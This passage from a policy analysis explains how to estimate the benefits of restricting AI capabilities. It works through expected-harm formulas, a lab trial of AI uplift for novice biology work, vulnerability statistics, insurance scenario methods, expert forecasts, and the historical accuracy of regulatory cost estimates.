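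Revenue wouldn't have shown the difference. Schools and universities often buy such tools for their students, and the surplus formula would have counted a university's payments for a tutor as a benefit to students whose grades were falling.

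## Estimating harms that have not yet happened

Analysts can estimate the harm from an epidemic or a wave of cyberattacks that hasn't happened by breaking the expected harm into factors and looking for evidence on each one. They can't run trials, as researchers could with AI tutors because schools already had them.

### The harm calculation

Safety standards, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, define risk by the probability and severity of harm. To value a restriction, the analyst also has to know how much of that risk comes from the capability and how much of it the rule would remove:

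Harm averted per year = P × L × C × R

P is the yearly chance of the harmful event if developers release the capability, and L is the loss if it happens. C is the share of P that is due to the capability. R is the share of the capability's contribution that the restriction would prevent.

C is where marginal risk enters. If the yearly chance would be P₀ without the capability, then C = (P − P₀) / P.

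*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supplies figures for a worked example. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. The report equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing both figures by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths and a loss of $11.8 trillion per epidemic.

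Suppose a government restricts one developer for two years, but a rival offers the same capability after six months. By the delay formula, the restriction prevents a quarter of the harm over those two years.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| P, yearly chance with the capability | 1.0% |
| L, loss per epidemic | $11.8 trillion |
| C, share due to the capability | 85% |
| R, share the restriction prevents | 25% |
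| **Harm averted per year** | **$25 billion** |

The same substitute must not reduce both C and R. An open-weight model that criminals can already download lowers C, because it contributes to the risk that exists without the new capability, while a model that arrives later lowers R.

Errors in the factors multiply. If a hypothetical cyberattack has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would cause a $50 billion loss, and C and R are both 30 percent, the expected harm averted is $90 million a year. The true figure is about $1 million if all four factors are three times too high, and about $7 billion if they are all three times too low.

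Such extremes are unlikely when the errors are independent, because some cancel. If the analyst is 90 percent sure that each factor lies between a third and three times its central value, the product has a 90 percent range of roughly a ninth to nine times its central value, or $10 million to $810 million. This assumes log-normal errors, meaning that "three times too high" and "three times too low" are equally likely. The range extends much further above the central value than below it, which raises the average to about $220 million. An analyst who multiplies the four best guesses gets $90 million and understates the expected harm by more than half.

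Estimates of P and C are often less independent than assumed, because someone who believes that AI models are very dangerous will tend to choose high values for both.

### A laboratory trial of marginal risk

Controlled experiments offer the best evidence on C before release. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for precise accounts of how a model would add to physical harm, and for realistic tests with proper controls. The research group Active Site ran the largest such test so far in the summer of 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

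The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Seventy-seven were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

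The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

With only nine successes, the study could hardly have detected an effect unless it was very large. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

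Other results from the trial favor the AI group. It succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

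These ratios can be converted into C if every attacker would use the model and laboratory success limits attacks. When a capability multiplies success by k, its share of the risk is 1 − 1/k. The central estimate of 1.42 gives 30 percent, the upper limit gives 62 percent, and any ratio below 1 counts as zero. The trial therefore supports a range from zero to about 60 percent, and an analyst who entered "no significant difference" as zero would be using only the bottom of that range.

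The range describes models from mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to find where the AI group went wrong in the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but only 29 of them used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the models therefore explains much of the failure, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41 percent success rate among the 29 may overstate how well novices in general would do, since the people who spotted the right materials were probably also better in the laboratory. Still, an analyst appraising a 2026 model should set C higher than the trial results suggest.

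It is hard to say how much higher. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. That ratio would make C 76 percent. But causing an epidemic also takes physical work, so the figure suits the planning stage of an attack better than the whole attack. The laboratory trial did test physical work, but it supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

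### Discovered flaws and exploited flaws

Software security has far more data, because companies and governments publish the flaws they find and record which ones attackers use. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one public count had reached 97,664 new flaws for the year by mid-November 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. It also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

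If the share of flaws that are exploited has stayed at 1.4 percent, the number exploited has doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,370 of 97,664. A steady share therefore doesn't show that AI has done no harm here.

Direct counts of exploited flaws mostly show a smaller rise. Cisco's threat researchers report that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's catalog of exploited flaws rose 37 percent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), so the monthly rate rose 67 percent. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the growth in Google's figures at almost 100 percent. The number of flaws attacked soon after publication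 has barely increased. The Next Web reports that about 200 came under attack within 31 days, against 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

The share of recorded security flaws that attackers have exploited is a poor measure, partly because the total number of recorded flaws is unreliable. More organizations can now issue the official numbers that identify flaws, which inflates the total without any change in attackers' behavior. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate the share for this reason. The number of exploited flaws can also be too small to give a precise rate. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.2 percent.

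An analyst might have correctly predicted before release that a model would double the number of known flaws. To estimate the harm, they would also have needed to know how many flaws attackers would use and how much damage each would cause. None of the counts shows how many of the extra attacks AI caused, so they don't provide a value for C. Google's researchers suspect that attackers use AI to study published repairs and work out how to attack systems that haven't installed them. If so, some of the harm comes indirectly from defenders' discoveries, and restricting flaw-finding would reduce both those discoveries and that harm.

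### Pricing an imagined attack

The most developed method for estimating the size of the loss, L, comes from terrorism insurance. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress created a program in which the federal government shares extreme terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has run a yearly "data call", which *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes in detail.

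The Treasury writes a scenario for an attack that has never happened, with enough detail for insurers to check it against their own policies. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash, the types of building affected and the time until cloud service returns, which is at most a week. Each insurer estimates its losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, then works out how much of the total it would pay and how much the government would pay. A contractor adds up the answers and removes the companies' names.

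All but the smallest insurers have had to participate since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. In one modeled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

The insurers estimate the cost of the attack but not its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the probability and applying the method to AI. One group writes a detailed catastrophe scenario. In the paper's example, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people ride. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. The organizers publish the scenario with the revised estimate of total risk, and the groups start again with a new scenario.

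The underlying mathematics is common in insurance. If events of type k arrive at random at a rate of λₖ a year and cost ξₖ on average, then:

Expected yearly loss = Σ λₖ × ξₖ

Suppose underwriters estimate that a cloud outage has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of $30 billion, and that an epidemic has a 0.1 percent chance and would cause a loss of $2 trillion. The expected loss is $2.6 billion a year, with $0.6 billion from the outage and $2 billion from the epidemic. But in about 98 years out of 100 neither event happens, and the standard deviation of the annual loss is about $63 billion. An analyst who relied on past losses would probably see a series of years without any and conclude that there was no risk.

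*Dark Speculation* gives a formula for this mistake. If an analyst who doesn't write scenarios notices an imagined risk with probability π, they understate the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 25 percent, they would miss about $1.95 billion of the $2.6 billion expected loss.

The scenarios also help in estimating C and R. The paper defines a type of scenario in which some earlier human or machine action would have prevented the catastrophe. In the subway story, the analyst can ask whether the terrorist could have chosen the nerve agent without the model, and whether a restriction would have kept the terrorist from getting access to the model. An analyst who has only a probability of "AI-assisted chemical attack" can't ask either question.

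The case for the method depends on whether the underwriters' errors average out to zero. The paper assumes they do, in which case the errors make the estimate less precise but not biased. That assumption is doubtful when no catastrophe ever occurs to correct the errors, particularly if the underwriters use similar commercial models. The paper recommends keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters, which should stop one group's fears from influencing the other's figures but wouldn't help if both groups held the same mistaken view of AI. Scenarios can also overlap, and adding two versions of the same attack counts it twice.

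In their August 2026 essay, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit ask the US government to run a version of the data call for AI catastrophes. They note that the terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and they expect underwriters to calm exaggerated fears and identify neglected risks. They answer the objection that AI disasters might cascade around the world by saying that insurers already estimate losses from bioweapons and cyberattacks, whatever the cause.

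Their reply works for L, because a hospital without power suffers the same loss whoever caused the outage. It doesn't help with P or C, which do depend on AI. The figures would also cover mainly insured losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers' exposure to AI agents is largely unpriced and that exclusions are growing. If insurers excluded AI from their policies, their estimated losses would fall while the harm to everyone else stayed the same. The exercise still seems well worth doing, as long as nobody treats the insurers' total as the loss to society.

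### Asking experts for probabilities

The probability P usually has to come from judgment. In an expert elicitation, the organizer defines an event precisely enough that anyone could later tell whether it happened, then asks each expert separately for a probability or a range. In many versions the experts then read each other's reasons and revise their answers.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put such questions to 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3 percent chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These estimates give a C of 80 percent, close to the 85 percent in the worked example. The median expert also thought that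 safeguards on the models, combined with compulsory screening of DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to 0.4 percent. That package would have an R of 92 percent, but a restriction on AI models alone would account for only part of the reduction.

Forecasts for longer periods need converting before they enter the calculation. If an expert gives an event probability F over n years, a constant yearly chance would be:

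P = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

A 10 percent chance over 25 years is about 0.42 percent a year if the yearly chance is constant, but that assumption may be wrong. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derived yearly risks from forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and found that specialists expected the yearly risk of a genetically engineered pandemic to nearly double after 2030 and to decline after 2050. A two-year restriction averts more harm if it falls in the higher-risk period.

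Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Nobody can check this directly for an epidemic with a yearly chance of 0.3 percent, so researchers test the same forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. In one such test, specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) predicted the results of the biology trial before it ended. They expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, and the AI group did no better than the internet group. The superforecasters came closer than the biosecurity and virology specialists, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

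Specialists have also underestimated how well AI models would score on a test. Most of those in the epidemic study did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. But they overestimated how much novices would gain from using models, so a single correction factor for expert bias wouldn't fix both errors.

After seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of an outbreak, and their answers moved closer together. Their closer agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, since they had all read the same trial. They also thought an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI. The simple formula used in the earlier conversion makes C 80 percent for a fivefold gain, but a doubling of the risk makes it only 50 percent. The forecasters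 evidently believe attackers face obstacles that laboratory skill doesn't remove.

Answers about extreme outcomes vary much more. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* discusses a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated the risks of AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens for months. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median probability given for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control within a century was 5 percent. The mean was 14.4 percent because some respondents gave very high figures.

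Harm averted is proportional to the probability P, so using the specialists' median instead of the superforecasters' multiplies the estimated benefit of a restriction by eight. A single average would hide this difference. It is better to run the calculation with a low, a middle and a high answer from the survey, and to report the break-even probability if the benefits exceed the costs for some answers but not others.

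### The virus research analysis

The closest a government has come to doing all this before deciding on a restriction was the US review of research on dangerous viruses. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Supporters said the experiments would help scientists recognize the next pandemic, while opponents feared that a laboratory accident could cause one. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Its final report, published in 2016, was more than 1,000 pages long.

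For accidents, Gryphon simulated how a spill or a needle stick could infect a worker, start a local outbreak and lead to a global pandemic, using different viruses and modifications. For theft and terrorism, it relied more on past cases and interviews. For benefits, it asked scientists what the experiments had contributed to vaccines and surveillance, and whether safer methods could have done the same.

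Gryphon found that few laboratory accidents would cause a local outbreak and that few of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Some modifications, such as making a coronavirus more transmissible, could raise the risk of a pandemic considerably, but many others added little to the danger of the natural strains that laboratories already kept.

Most of these results were relative. Gryphon compared a modified virus with its natural counterpart and largely avoided estimating how often either would escape, because data on human error in laboratories were too poor. This comparison measures marginal risk well but leaves P unknown. A tenfold increase in risk may be acceptable if the original risk is negligible, but not if it is serious. Gryphon also described the benefits in words, not numbers, so nobody could subtract the risks from them.

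Scientists who did estimate absolute risks disagreed so widely that Gryphon's caution was understandable. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby multiplied a 0.2 percent yearly chance of an infection in a high-security laboratory by a 5 to 60 percent chance that it would spread widely. They estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic, or 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had carried out some of the disputed experiments, allowed for his own laboratory's precautions and concluded that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two probabilities differ by a factor of at least three million, although both sides used similar chains of multiplication. Fouchier's figure is hard to believe because it assumes that each precaution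 works almost independently of the others, when one careless or untruthful employee could defeat several at once.

The government's biosecurity advisory board drew on Gryphon's analysis in 2016 when it concluded that only a small subset of the experiments needed extra oversight. In December 2017 NIH ended the pause, and its parent department began to require a special review of proposals likely to create enhanced pandemic viruses. The analysis helped officials decide which experiments to restrict, even though it couldn't show whether the pause had done more good than harm. A ranking of AI capabilities by marginal risk could help in the same way, and it needs much less data than a total in dollars.

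### Valuing a catastrophe

US agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with compliance costs in dollars. Economists infer it mostly from the extra wages people accept for dangerous work. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them receive $10 million for one expected death. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million. In the bioterrorism example, $100 billion for 12,000 deaths implies about $8.3 million per death. At the department's figure, the same deaths would come to $158 billion.

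The method works for small risks spread over many people, but it becomes unreliable as the risk to each person grows. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death wouldn't accept $10 million for certain death. At $13.2 million each, the lives of all eight billion people now alive would be valued at roughly a thousand times the world's yearly output. That total also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

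The economist Charles Jones deals with this by comparing the welfare of a society that survives with that of one that doesn't. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use. Society should keep using it until the gain from another year of growth equals the expected loss:

g = δ × v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones sets v at about 6 today, based on estimates of the value of a statistical life. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another purchase. With these numbers, society should stop when v reaches 10.

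How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplies by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
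| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

A society with γ at 1 should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while one with γ at 2 should stop within five years. Economists disagree about the right value, and wage data from ordinary jobs are weak evidence of how people would value being 55 times richer. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk of extinction in Jones's model rises to around 25 percent or more even at the higher values of γ, because people are then trading one risk of death against another.

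The simple version assumes that the yearly risk stays at 1 percent however long society studies the technology, and that the only choice is when to stop for good. A temporary restriction makes sense mainly if the risk can fall in the meantime. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) allows for this by letting safety spending lower the chance of catastrophe. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of output per head. In most of the paper's cases, the best policy is to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

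His answer depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk, much as the value of a restriction depends on R. One percent of US output is about $860 a person. If spending that amount once cut a 1 percent risk of death by a tenth, the benefit would be worth $10,000 a person, but if it cut the risk by one part in 200, the benefit would be worth only $500 and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

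## How accurate earlier cost estimates proved

Economists have checked dozens of official estimates of what a rule would cost by comparing an agency's advance (ex ante) estimate with a later (ex post) estimate of what companies actually spent. Nobody can check Jones's figures for the risk of extinction against experience in this way. Most of the rules studied concern pollution or safety at work. Agencies overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them, but the evidence doesn't support marking down all official estimates of what an AI restriction would cost, and it is weakest for bans.

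### What the comparisons found

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both an agency's cost estimate and a reasonably detailed later study. They found 25, of which 18 came from EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California and three from other countries. They called an estimate accurate if the later figure was within 25 percent of it or inside its stated range of error.

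The paper's abstract reports 12 overestimates and six underestimates, but the detailed results show only two underestimates of total cost. Agencies' estimates for five other rules were about right, and the researchers couldn't classify the remaining six. The better figures to cite are in the version published a year later, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), which covers 28 rules and reports 14 overestimates and three underestimates of total cost.

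The working paper also has some evidence that agencies' estimates improved. Agencies overestimated the total cost of all five federal rules issued before 1981, when the White House expanded its oversight of rulemaking. They did so for only five of the 11 later rules that the researchers could classify.

The White House's own review, OMB's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), applied the same 25 percent standard to 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996, and its results were less one-sided. Among the 40 rules with usable cost data, agencies overestimated costs for 16, underestimated them for 12 and were about right for 12. Their benefit estimates were worse, with 19 too high and only two too low. The ratio of benefits to costs was worse than predicted for 22 rules and better for 14, though OMB treated missing cost or benefit figures as accurate when calculating these ratios. Citing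 only the review's cost results would therefore make regulation look better than its full results do.

Resources for the Future, a research institution in Washington, later commissioned new studies instead of collecting old ones. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarizes 34 comparisons from nine case studies. Agencies overestimated costs in ten of the 12 cost comparisons and underestimated them in two. In the 22 comparisons of benefits or effectiveness, they overestimated in ten, underestimated in six and were about right in six. Morgenstern calls this a slight tendency to overestimate both.

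Ten out of 12 may overstate the tendency, because nine of the ten come from two case studies. One covers energy standards for five household appliances, and the other covers a water treatment loan program in four states. The five appliance standards are closer to one observation than to five, because one department set them all using similar methods.

Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, applied a stricter standard of evidence. They examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules and graded each study on its data and methods. They could judge the accuracy of EPA's total cost estimate for only three rules. The estimate was probably too high for two and about right for one. EPA's estimate of the cost per plant or per ton of pollution was probably too high for four rules and too low for two. They declined to conclude that EPA generally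 overestimates or underestimates costs. The journal version, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2023), covers the same 28 studies.

Most of the European evidence comes from environmental rules. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten surveys, including several from Europe. A 2006 study of eight British rules found five overestimates, two underestimates and one accurate figure. Another study from that year found that the ex ante estimates for four of five European Union rules were at least double the later cost. Estimates for the Dutch environmental plan of 1988 were much more accurate. Five of its eight measures cost less than expected, but the estimated total, slightly over €12 billion, was only 13 percent too high. The researchers attributed this accuracy to unusually good Dutch statistics.

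| Review | Rules or comparisons with a cost finding | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 11, including any unclassified | 3 |
| OMB, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British study, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| European Union study, 2006 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Morgenstern, 2018 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

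Adding up the columns would count some rules twice, because Simpson notes that OMB took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, and several other surveys also recombine older studies. Simpson also writes that overestimates were the majority in every survey, but they made up only 16 of OMB's 40 cases.

### Cost per unit and number of units

The total cost of a rule is the cost per unit multiplied by the number of units. A unit may be a factory, a ton of pollution or an acre of crops. Agencies can get either number wrong, and the two errors have different implications.

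EPA and OSHA showed no consistent bias in their estimates of unit costs. According to the working paper, they overestimated the unit cost of six rules and underestimated that of six others. Their total cost estimates were too high mainly because they expected the rules to remove more pollution, or protect more workers from exposure, than the rules did. When a rule removes half the expected pollution, companies may spend half as much, but the public also gets half the benefit.

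Errors in the two numbers can also cancel out. Harrington and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a rule that is expected to make 100 plants cut their emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at $200,000 each. There turn out to be 200 plants, each of which had been emitting only 50 units a day and spends $100,000 to comply. The total cost is $20 million, as estimated.

| | Expected | Actual |
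|---|---|---|
| Plants | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$20m** | **$20m** |
| Total reduction, units a day | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | $2,667 | $4,000 |

The analyst's estimate of the total cost is exactly right, although the estimates of the number of plants, their emissions and the cost per plant are all wrong. Each unit of emissions reduction costs 50 percent more than expected.

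Incomplete compliance can even make an underestimate look like an overestimate. When OSHA set a standard in 1976 for emissions from coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, it underestimated what each reduction would cost. Many companies didn't fully comply, so the industry spent far less than OSHA had forecast, and the tables list the rule as an overestimate of total cost. Four of the working paper's 12 overestimates carry a note that compliance differed substantially from what the agency had assumed.

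### Why the estimates were wrong

The usual explanation for overestimates is innovation. Agencies tend to price the equipment that exists when they write a rule, and companies then find something cheaper. When OSHA limited exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, manufacturers commercialized a new process within a year, and their direct costs came to 20 to 25 percent of the forecast. EPA expected most car plants to comply with a rule on paint fumes by installing expensive equipment to treat the fumes, but Fraas and colleagues report that companies mostly reformulated the paint. Carmakers lowered the cost further by negotiating with their paint suppliers for all their plants at once.

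Sometimes no new technology was needed. In the 1970s, officials estimated that a limit on a pesticide residue in beef would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Once the limit was official, farmers changed how they managed their herds and had to destroy three.

Regulators can also underestimate costs by counting on technology that doesn't yet work. EPA's 2010 renewable fuel standard relied on companies learning to make large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, which they failed to do at commercial scale. In 2013, the price of the credits that fuel companies needed to comply rose to as much as 1,400 percent above EPA's cost estimate, though speculation probably explains part of the gap.

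If a government postpones a rule because of an industry's high cost estimate, companies have more time to find cheaper ways to comply. The estimate then looks exaggerated, even though it might have been about right had the rule taken effect at once.

A wrong baseline was the most common cause of error that Fraas and colleagues identified, affecting eight of the 13 rules. It can make an estimate too high or too low. EPA overestimated what it would cost power plants to reduce sulfur dioxide partly because it didn't foresee that railroad deregulation would make low-sulfur coal cheaper to ship. That and other outside changes would have removed about two million tons of emissions without the rule. In its analysis of the renewable fuel standard, EPA assumed that gasoline would become almost twice as expensive as ethanol, so switching to ethanol would save money. The two prices stayed close, so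 most of the expected savings didn't occur.

Relying on industry figures usually raises cost estimates. Companies know more than the agency about their own costs, and they have a reason to exaggerate them. They may also quote the price of off-the-shelf equipment because they see no point in designing something better for a rule that might never take effect. In 1997 Hart Hodges compared early estimates, mostly from industry, with later ones for 12 rules, and 11 of the early estimates were more than double the later ones. Industry's early estimates for the sulfur dioxide program went as high as $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150.

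EPA's own forecast was much more accurate than that tenfold gap suggests, though campaigners often cite the gap as proof that regulators exaggerate costs. The agency expected the first phase to cost $700 million to $1.5 billion a year, and later studies put the actual cost in 1995 and 1996 at $700 million to $900 million.

Agencies are more likely to correct underestimates than overestimates before a rule is final, because companies complain when an estimate is far too low, and nobody has the same incentive to point out that one is far too high. Agencies may also choose a high figure deliberately. Some laws require them to show that companies can afford a particular technology, and an upper bound is easier to defend in court.

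Agencies often weaken a rule between proposing and adopting it. One study found cost-saving changes in all 12 rules it covered. If officials make such changes days before publication, their economists may have no time to recalculate the cost, and the published estimate is then for a stricter rule than the one companies must obey. Harrington and colleagues base this explanation on anecdotes and know of no formal study of how often this happens.

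Official analyses generally leave out indirect costs such as discouraged investment, slower innovation and the management time a rule takes up, which makes their estimates too low. In models of the whole American economy, the long-run social cost of environmental regulation has been 30 to 50 percent higher than direct compliance spending. Other methods give a much wider range. In one study of 11 industries, each dollar of reported spending on pollution control was associated with a rise of only 80 cents in total costs, while a study of steelmaking found a rise of up to $12.

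The same omissions affect national totals. In its 2005 review, OMB estimated that major federal rules cost $34 billion to $39 billion a year. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) reports that experts generally acknowledge this is too low, and that a study for the Small Business Administration used a different approach and estimated $1 trillion.

EPA and OSHA made errors in both directions when estimating unit costs, and their estimates of total costs tended to be too high. This record doesn't support some economists' expectation that agencies generally understate costs to justify their own rules. But an agency can also favor its rule by exaggerating the benefits, and OMB's count of 19 overestimates of benefits against two underestimates is consistent with that. Those overestimates could also have occurred because companies didn't fully comply. Fraas and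 colleagues say that the studies they reviewed can't be used to test officials' motives.

### Problems with the scorecards

Agencies can overestimate costs in most cases without being biased. Simpson points out that costs are probably skewed, with many moderate outcomes and a few very expensive ones. An unbiased forecast equals the average of the possible outcomes, and the expensive ones pull that average up, so the actual cost will usually be lower than the forecast.

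Unbiased forecasts can overestimate total cost more often than they underestimate it, even if neither the unit cost nor the number of units is skewed. Suppose the two are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Their product, the total cost, averages 0.25, so that is the correct forecast. The chance that the product falls below a value t is t − t × ln(t), which is about 60 percent for t = 0.25. A perfect forecaster would therefore overestimate the cost of about six rules in ten. The underestimates would be fewer but larger, so the errors would balance.

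Average ratios are also misleading. Suppose an agency estimates $200 million for one rule and $50 million for another, and both turn out to cost $100 million. One estimate is double the true cost and the other is half, so the two errors are proportionally equal. But the ratios of estimated to actual cost are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, and a reader might conclude that the agency's estimates are 25 percent too high. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this, because the logarithms of 2 and 0.5 cancel.

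Averaging the ratios of estimated to actual cost can make an unbiased forecast look too high, even when the average is based on logarithms. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, $100 million is an unbiased forecast in dollars. The possible ratios are 2 and 0.67, which have an ordinary average of 1.33 and a logarithmic average of about 1.15. Checking whether forecasts are right on average in dollars therefore requires comparing the dollar amounts themselves.

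Simpson did this by fitting a straight line to 18 rules for which total costs were available from before and after:

Actual cost = a + b × estimated cost

If estimates are unbiased, a should be 0 and b should be 1. Simpson found a to be −0.09 and b to be 0.95, neither significantly different from those values. With a standard error of 0.084, the 95 percent range for b runs from about 0.77 to 1.13, so each extra dollar of estimated cost could have brought anywhere from 77 cents to $1.13 of actual cost. In the published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson warns that failing to find a bias in limited and noisy data is not strong evidence that there is none.

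Individual estimates were often far off. One rule in the sample cost nearly five times its estimate, and another cost less than a tenth of its estimate. That wide range matters more to someone deciding on a single restriction than whether the errors average out.

Cost figures compiled after a rule takes effect are also estimates, because nobody observes what companies would have spent without the rule. Hahn, Litan and Malik urged OMB to describe such shortcomings in their comments on a draft of its review. OMB and Harrington and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about one forecast. EPA had predicted that withdrawing the weedkiller dinoseb would cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year, but it then let them use a cheaper substitute. Harrington and colleagues counted a small saving and classified the forecast as too high. OMB classified it as too low, because nobody had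 estimated how much of the crop farmers lost by using a less effective product.

The appliance study in Morgenstern's review has a similar weakness. It credits the energy standards with all the improvement beyond the Energy Department's forecast, although manufacturers might have made some of it anyway. If so, the study exaggerates how far the department overestimated the cost of its standards.

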